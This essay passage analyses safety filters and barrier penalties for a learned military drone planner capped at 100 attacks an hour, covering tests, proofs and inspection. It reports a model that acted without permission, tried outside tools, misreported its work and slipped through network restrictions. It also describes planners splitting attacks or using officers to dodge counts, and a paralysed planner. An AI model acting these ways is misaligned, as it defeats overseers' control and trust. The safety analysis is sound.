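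In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) looked for this dependence. One of them works at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped fund the study. They trained 880 agents, using ten random starts for each setup, to balance a pendulum or to dock a simulated spacecraft under a speed limit that tightened as the spacecraft got closer. They tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

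The study compared four filters. Two switch to a backup controller, and two use barrier conditions to adjust the agent's action. Within each pair, one filter uses a predefined safe set, and the other determines what is safe by simulating the backup controller. The table shows how often agents docked successfully in two dimensions after training with proximal policy optimization. In some setups, the agent also received a penalty whenever the filter intervened.

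| Filter used in training | No penalty: filter on | No penalty: filter off | Penalty: filter on | Penalty: filter off | Violations per run with penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, predefined set | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, simulated backup | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Barrier, predefined set | 96% | 23% | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Barrier, simulated backup | 96% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 156 |

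Without a penalty, agents trained behind a barrier filter docked in 96% of runs with the filter on and in about a fifth of runs with it off. The penalty prevented most of this drop, but the last column shows that agents trained with it still broke the speed limits about 150 times per run once the filter was off. They had learned to dock but not to respect the limits, which a designer who looked only at the success rate would miss.

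The size of the penalty may explain it. Agents lost 0.001 points per intervention, or about 0.2 points over the roughly 200 interventions in a run with the predefined barrier filter, while a successful docking earned 1 point. Hamilton and colleagues did not test larger penalties for interventions. They also trained agents without a filter, which lost at least 0.1 points per violation and averaged about one violation per run. They conclude that penalising violations without a filter was the most effective setup overall, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the penalty per violation was at least 100 times the penalty per intervention.

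Chance also affected the results. Agents trained with a penalty but no filter docked in 68% to 93% of runs across the four sets of experiments, although the type of filter played no part in their training. How much agents depended on the filter also varied with the random start and the task. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with both the penalty and the predefined barrier filter succeeded in 89% of runs whether the filter was on or off, and averaged only six violations with it off.

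When the training program recorded the filter's correction as if the agent had chosen it, agents trained with proximal policy optimization almost never docked, even with the filter on. Designers of a military planner might make the same mistake by deleting blocked orders from its training records.

A penalty for blocked orders would not replace the graded cost either, because it would teach the planner not to request the 101st action but give it no reason to stop at 76.

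### Putting the barrier into the training score

A training program can use the barrier condition both to filter actions and to score them. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and de Sa (2025) correct unsafe actions during training and add a barrier term to the reward, so that the robot learns to prefer safer actions. They tested this method on navigation tasks and a humanoid robot, and report that the trained robot can operate safely without a filter. For a strict ceiling, that result would suggest that the backstop will intervene less often, but it would not justify removing the backstop.

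In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) used the barrier condition only in the reward when training simulated vehicles to cross a busy intersection. The penalty was zero when an action met the condition and otherwise grew with the violation, up to a maximum of 1. They compared this with penalties based on distance and on time to collision.

The total score was the number of vehicles that got through minus the number of collisions, with a small deduction for rough driving. Averaged over all the settings tried, it was 7.2 with the barrier penalty, −2.3 with time to collision and −2.8 with distance. At each method's best setting, the scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5. The barrier penalty's advantage over time to collision therefore came mostly from being easier to tune. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated the corrections a filter would make, without applying them. At the best settings, the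 barrier penalty still needed some correction (1.3% by their measure), but less than time to collision (1.9%) or distance (10%).

This kind of penalty would apply when a military planner requests more than the filter's allowance for that minute. If the allowance is 20 and the planner requests 30, it is penalized for the excess of ten. Requesting exactly 20 carries no penalty, so the planner's requests would still cluster at the allowance. The graded penalty therefore has to begin below the allowance.

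None of these experiments involved a military planner or a cap on the number of actions.

### Does a margin create a second limit?

As the previous section showed, an ordinary barrier filter guarantees almost no lasting margin. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) make this point about filters that keep a language model's text below a toxicity threshold. Text can pass such a filter while coming arbitrarily close to the threshold, where a small error in the toxicity score may mean the text is actually unsafe.

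Their alternative has an inner edge. If h is the distance to the threshold and ε is the required margin, they use the function

V = ln(h / (h − ε)),

which tends to infinity at the margin instead of at the threshold. They also choose a larger target distance. Whenever the text comes closer than the target, the filter pushes it back. In their idealised model, text that starts beyond the target distance never comes closer than the target.

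Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a tiny artificial language model that handles two tokens, with a threshold of 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and a target distance of 0.3. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.080 with an ordinary barrier filter and 0.340 with theirs. In 1.3% of runs the text still entered the margin, which the proof rules out. They suspect this happened because the program makes its corrections in steps, while the proof assumes continuous control.

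The margin helped less against larger deliberate disturbances. It cut the share of runs that crossed the threshold from 55% to 18% with a disturbance of 0.10, but only from 78% to 65% with a disturbance of 0.20. The filter also used about 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary filter.

Applied to a count of attacks, a target distance of 20 would create a second limit at 80, because the filter can't push the count back down. A planner that gains from every attack would reach 80 in every busy hour.

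This is still an improvement if the aim is to leave room for miscounts, because 20 actions remain in reserve wherever the cluster is. It does less to reassure an adversary, who may learn of the inner limit and see a force that always reaches it. Commanders may also come to see the 20 actions as spare capacity and ask to use them.

The hybrid's graded cost spreads planners out between 60 and 95 actions, but it can also make them cluster at 95. The planner stops there for any stake between 9.4 and 11.9 points, and the software caps stakes at 10, so every stake above 9.4 leads to 95 actions. If stakes follow the Pareto law described earlier, about 1% of hours end at 95 when the exponent is 2, and about a third do when it is 0.5. The cluster would grow if commanders gave the maximum score to every target they cared about.

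Raising the ceiling on stakes to 20 and the weight to 115 would reduce the cluster's share of hours from a third to about 24%, but a planner with an ordinary stake of 1 would stop at 70 actions instead of 76.

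## Checking the finished design: proof of the ceiling and tests of behaviour

The hybrid design rests on two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the planner never takes more than 100 actions in any rolling hour. This depends only on the backstop, and engineers can prove it if a short list of assumptions holds. The second is that the planner stops short of that limit, at 76 actions when each is worth 1 point and never past 95. For a trained planner, this is a prediction about learned behaviour, which operators can test but not prove.

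### Why a penalty is not a ceiling

A trained planner can exceed its cap despite a barrier penalty, as the section on training explained. The penalty in the training code shows an inspector what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the planner will do. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) likewise argue that a penalty in a robot's reward discourages violations but does not ensure that each action is safe.

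Good test results don't prove that a planner will always stay within a hard limit. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to follow routes that deliberately led outside a permitted zone. A vehicle trained with a small penalty for violations stayed in its lane in only 1.8% of 10,000 test runs, while one trained with a large penalty stayed in it every time. In a harder task, a drone had to fly a loop without rising above three metres. With the large penalty, it stayed below that height in 99.9% of runs and never exceeded it by more than four millimetres.

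Even 10,000 successful test runs in a row do not prove that a planner will never break its limit. If no failure occurs in n independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is 3 in 10,000. If each run represents one hour of war, ten planners working around the clock complete 240 hours a day, and at that rate one of them would break its limit about every two weeks. The calculation also assumes that the war resembles the tests.

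A recent commercial case shows how hard it is to train a model to respect its limits. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, which carries a Reuters report, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns*. Astra is not a military planner, and the reports don't mention a barrier penalty. But the model also did not always accurately disclose what it had done, which is a good reason never to rely on a planner's own count of its actions.

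### What the proof has to cover

The counter described earlier stores the times of the last 100 orders and releases the next only when the oldest is at least an hour old. If tₖ is the time of the kth order, the rule guarantees that

tₖ ≥ tₖ₋₁₀₀ + 60 minutes.

Suppose that some period of less than 60 minutes contained 101 orders. The first and last would be less than 60 minutes apart, which the rule forbids. The proof uses no facts about the planner, so it holds however the planner was trained and whatever it orders.

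The proof assumes that the counter works as described and that every attack goes through it. Most of the effort goes into making sure the real system meets these assumptions. The works named here do not do this for a military counter, so the requirements below come from reasoning about the example.

The counter must still enforce its limit after a restart. If a power cut wiped its memory, it would allow another 100 orders at once, so after any loss of data it should assume that it has just released 100 and wait an hour. It also needs its own clock, which no outside signal can set. Otherwise an enemy could fake the satellite time signal, move the clock forward by an hour and make the counter discard all 100 stored orders as too old to count. If the counter's own clock may run up to 1% fast, waiting 60.6 minutes by that clock guarantees a full hour.

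The filter must also classify each message by the number of munitions it can release, and add at least that number to the count. If one message can launch a salvo of four, the filter adds four, even if the planner labels the flight as reconnaissance. The filter blocks any message it doesn't recognise, so engineers can check a finite list of message types. They could not do this if the filter had to judge the purpose of each attack, as a broad exemption for self-defence would require.

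The planner must also have no route to the drones that bypasses the filter. Drones can enforce this by accepting only orders that carry the filter's digital signature. Each order should name one drone and have a unique number, because otherwise someone could copy a signed order and send it again. Such gaps occur in practice. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that an OpenAI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot.

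An otherwise correct counter can fail because of timing. If two orders arrive at the same instant, the program may check both while the count is still 99 and let both pass. It must therefore check the count and add to it in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

A cap on orders per hour also doesn't guarantee the same cap on strikes per hour if flight times vary. Suppose the planner sends 100 drones on a 25-minute flight at noon and another 100 on a five-minute flight at 1 p.m. The counter allows this, but all 200 strikes land within 40 minutes. If flights take between 5 and 25 minutes, the counter has to use an 80-minute window to guarantee at most 100 strikes in any hour.

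Finally, the proof has to cover lost communication. If jamming holds up 50 orders and the network delivers them all when the link returns, the drones will attack in a burst. Each order should therefore expire after a few minutes. An expired order should still count toward the cap, because the filter can't know whether the drone received it. Drones that lose contact with the filter must not start new attacks, and the cap must stay where it is unless a signed message raises it. An enemy who jams the link can then reduce the number of actions available to the planner but can't increase it. Jamming shouldn't be enough to raise the cap, because it may be easier than forging an authenticated signal, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* when discussing systems that detect a first strike.

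### Proving a counter and verifying a learned barrier

Control engineers often prove safety with a *barrier certificate*, a function of the system's state that separates the states where the system starts from those it must never reach. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give a general definition. In its simplest form, the function B must satisfy three conditions, for some numbers γ ≤ δ < η:

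- B is at most γ in every starting state.
- B is at least η in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most δ now, it is at most δ after the next step.

What they call robust safety requires the last condition to hold for every possible input, which in the example is whatever the planner orders. If the count runs until an officer resets it, B can be the count itself, with γ = 0, δ = 100 and η = 101. The filter never releases an order that would take the count from 100 to 101, so all three conditions hold.

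Other limits need a more complicated function. To keep a drone out of a protected zone, a filter must allow for the wind, the drone's speed and how sharply it can turn. Designers may train a neural network on a sample of states to serve as the barrier function, but the network may be wrong in the states between them. The designers then need a formal check of the whole state space, as *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains.

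Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, developed a faster way to do this check. Their program divides the state space into small regions. In each region, it puts straight-line upper and lower bounds on the network, the network's slope and the system's motion. It then checks whether the barrier condition holds in the worst case these bounds allow. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region in two and checks each half. If it finds a state that breaks the condition, the network is not a valid barrier function.

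The program verified all six test networks. On the easiest benchmark, it took 1.66 seconds and examined 1,432 regions, while an older solver took 635 seconds. The hardest benchmark used a network of the same size, with two layers of 64 units, but the program took almost 36 minutes and examined about three million regions. These networks are tiny compared with a modern planner. A simple running count has only 101 permitted values, and a person can check the argument by hand.

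Some large systems are easier to verify because they are *monotone*, meaning that raising the state or the inputs never lowers the next state. Alavi and colleagues prove that if every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone. Their program then needs to check only the boundaries of finitely many cells. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas it grows exponentially for methods that treat the system as a black box. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables.

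A count that only an officer can reset fits this description. A rolling count fits less well, because a busier past hour reduces what the filter may release next, but the short proof above covers it.

#### Filters that protect a learning system

Yun and colleagues use a filter with a backup policy, like those described earlier, so they don't have to verify a learned barrier function. They train the backup policy to steer the robot into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. The backup policy itself needs no proof, because the filter checks its simulated path every time.

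The guarantee still assumes that the filter has an accurate model of the robot's motion, that engineers have proved the final region is safe, that the robot starts somewhere from which the backup works, and that the filter updates often enough. A cap on attacks easily meets the equivalent conditions. The backup is to hold fire, which works from every permitted count, and predicting its effect on the count requires no physical model.

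With the filter, the robots stayed within their limits in every test run of both tasks. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained drone, none of its runs were safe. When they added it to a drone trained without it, every run was safe, but the drone followed its route 41% to 45% less accurately. The filter kept the drone safe, and training with the filter helped it follow its route more accurately. The hybrid design similarly relies on the backstop to enforce the limit and on training to shape the planner's behaviour, so proving that the backstop works doesn't show how the planner will behave.

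Changed conditions can widen this gap. Cinun and Hu built a filter with a backup manoeuvre for a four-legged robot that navigates with a laser sensor. Their proof covers a simplified model of the robot and covers the backup manoeuvre only at sampled moments. In one heavily altered simulated environment, the robot succeeded in 61.4% of trials, but in only 6.2% when they trained it with a cruder estimate of how the filter changes its actions. The filter worked the same way in both cases. These figures measure successful navigation, not whether the robot kept to its limits, but they show how much behaviour behind a filter can vary.

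### What another state could verify

Operators can inspect their own software, but a rival state has no reason to believe what they report. Treaty talks are unlikely to produce a binding rule soon, so a state that wants its cap to reassure others would have to offer evidence itself.

Patell and Guest examine the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their options is the *active shield*, a weapon with a built-in lock that lets it fire only in response to an attack. They consider this speculative and well outside normal defence policy. Permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, are a partial precedent. However, they restrain individuals, whereas an active shield's lock would restrain the state that owns the weapon.

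A lock that enforces "no first strike" must determine whether an attack has taken place. Patell and Guest call this a complex classification problem, and both sides have reasons to corrupt it. The owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, and the enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. Each side would also argue for a definition that it secretly knows how to exploit. A geofence, which disables a weapon outside a permitted area, only needs the weapon's location. Patell and Guest therefore expect a narrow constraint like this to be easier to agree on, harder to deceive and perhaps easier to verify.

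A cap on munitions requires an equally narrow check of how many munitions the force has released in the past hour. It is simpler than a geofence in one respect, because counting releases does not require a satellite signal to establish position. This advantage disappears if the cap exempts attacks made in self-defence, since the filter must then determine who attacked first.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties that remain even with a simple lock. Inspectors need to know that the owner hasn't tampered with the lock since they last saw it, and that the owner isn't building other weapons without one. A lock also does little to reassure an adversary if it covers only a small part of the arsenal. For example, if a force has 500 drones that take orders through the counter and 2,000 that accept orders from elsewhere, even a perfect proof covers only the 500.

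#### What an inspector could see

An inspector could examine the counter's code, seal the hardware and send the counter 150 dummy orders to see whether it stops after 100. The inspector would not need access to the planner or its list of targets. Between visits, an adversary could count launches with radar. If it saw 101 launches in an hour by drones that the cap covers, it would know that the cap had failed.

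A graded penalty can't be checked this way. No one can tell from the counts alone whether the penalty is weak or the targets were valuable. States are unlikely to share the scores and stakes needed to find out, because these reveal which targets they most want to destroy.

If the planner is a trained network, even full disclosure might not be enough. Patell and Guest point out that anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A state would therefore have to show that its planner learned restraint and that nobody had changed the planner afterwards. Methods for verifying such claims are still at an early stage. A state's intentions can also change when new officials take over or when it becomes strong enough to ignore its promises.

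The graded penalty might still reassure an adversary indirectly. Patell and Guest argue that restraint can be useful without being certain, because an adversary already unsure of the danger may need only a little more confidence to hold back from war. A force whose launches stay well below the cap for months gives some evidence of restraint. But an update could change the planner overnight, so only the cap gives outsiders an assurance they can check directly.

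### A test procedure for the planner

The operators can test the planner's behaviour more thoroughly than any outsider. They should use a simulator and take the counts from the filter's log, for the reason that Astra's inaccurate reports illustrate. Before they begin, they should write down which results would count as failure, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result after seeing it. The procedure has five steps:

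1. Run the planner through many simulated hours and compare the counts near the limit with a smooth curve. Economists do this with tax data. They fit a curve to the incomes further from a threshold, extend it to the threshold, and treat any excess of people there as bunching.
2. Move the cap and the graded cost together, and repeat the same hours to see whether a cluster moves with them, as in the test suggested earlier for language models. A cluster that stays where it was may only reflect the number of drones available.
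3. Look for splitting. Add up actions across all groups, weapon types and time windows, and check whether activity that the filter doesn't count rises as the gap shrinks.
4. Switch the backstop off and see whether the planner still respects the limit.
5. Record how often the backstop acts, both in the simulator and later in service.

The second step works only if the planner receives the current cap as an input. A network trained with a fixed cap of 100 may have learned that number, in which case its cluster will stay at 100 when the operators move the cap to 120. The operators would then have to retrain it before drawing any conclusion.

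To test for splitting, the operators can also change the counting rule. Suppose the filter counts only attacks with more than four drones, and the planner usually sends four. If the operators raise the threshold to six and the planner starts sending six, it is choosing the size of its salvos to avoid the count. The operators should also check the orders that the planner passes to people. If it refers two orders an hour to an officer while the gap is above 40, and nine an hour once the gap is below 20, it is probably using the officer to avoid the penalty.

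Switching the backstop off shows whether the planner has come to depend on it, as many of the simulated spacecraft described earlier did. A planner that fails this test can still be under a proven ceiling, but in service it will rely on the backstop to stay within its limits, so any fault in the backstop will have immediate consequences.

The simulated hours should include conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as deadlines, jamming, large numbers of decoys and sudden cuts to the cap, because a planner that behaves well only in familiar conditions is most likely to fail when the fighting changes.

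### An example with invented counts

Suppose the operators test two trained planners, A and B, on the hybrid design from the previous section. Each planner faces the same 1,000 simulated hours, with 200 targets per hour. The stake varies between hours according to the Pareto law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1 point. The software treats any stake above 10 points as 10.

The table shows how many hours ended at each distance from the cap. The "expected" column gives the results for a planner that maximises its score exactly. The other numbers are invented.

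| Actions left at the end of the hour | Expected | Planner A, cap 100 | Planner A, cap 120 | Planner B, cap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 0 | 12 | 15 | 931 |
| 20 to 24 | 598 | 560 | 552 | 52 |
| 15 to 19 | 258 | 246 | 251 | 13 |
| 10 to 14 | 101 | 95 | 92 | 4 |
| 5 to 9 | 43 | 31 | 36 | 0 |
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 56 | 54 | 0 |

Before the test, the operators decided that a planner would fail if more than 5 of the 1,000 hours ended within four actions of the cap, or if more than 50 ended with at least 25 actions unused while worthwhile targets remained. An exact planner would score zero on both measures, so these thresholds allow for some imperfect learning.

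Planner A fails the first criterion, with 56 hours near the cap. The operators can see the cluster even without the expected values. Each band contains about 41% as many hours as the one before it, falling from 560 to 246 to 95. If the pattern continued, the next two bands would contain about 39 and 16 hours, but the last band has 56, an excess of 40. Chance would rarely produce an excess of more than about 10.

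The cluster of hours that end near the cap also moves when the cap does. When the operators raise the cap to 120 and move the graded penalty with it, 54 hours end within four actions of the new cap. If the planner had stopped near 100 because it ran out of drones, those hours would have ended with 20 to 24 actions left.

Suppose the filter's log shows that the backstop blocked at least one order in 49 of the 56 hours, and suppose the planner took an average of 131 actions in those 49 hours with the backstop off. The ceiling held throughout the test, but the learned penalty had little effect in the hours when the planner most needed restraint.

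To find the cause, the operators could look at what the 56 hours have in common. If 50 of them had a deadline, the planner probably saw too few deadlines in training. The operators could then train it on more deadlines and repeat the whole test, preferably on new hours, because a planner can improve on the old hours without improving in general.

#### Paralysis

Planner B never comes within nine actions of the cap, so it would pass any test that checked only for clustering, splitting or blocked orders. Yet in each of 931 hours it left at least 25 actions unused while at least 100 targets remained, each worth at least 1 point. If it took only 20 actions in a typical hour, it would leave more than 50 useful ones unused.

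This could happen because the penalty in training was too large, or because the planner is so unsure of the count that it treats every action as dangerous. The vehicle that Yun and colleagues trained with a large penalty had a milder version of the problem. It never left its lane, but its average sideways error was about twice as large as with their own method, which was equally safe.

OpenAI faces a similar trade-off with its commercial models. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report Mint carries, that the company must balance "staying within scope" against "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Astra had improved on laziness but still did not meet the company's safety standard.

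Paralysis is a safety problem as well as a loss of military value. It could leave a force undefended, and commanders who saw their planner ignore obvious threats might switch off the penalty or demand a much higher cap. Operators would not learn of the paralysis in time from the backstop's log, because a planner that hardly acts never reaches the backstop, so they also need a record of the worthwhile targets the planner left alone.
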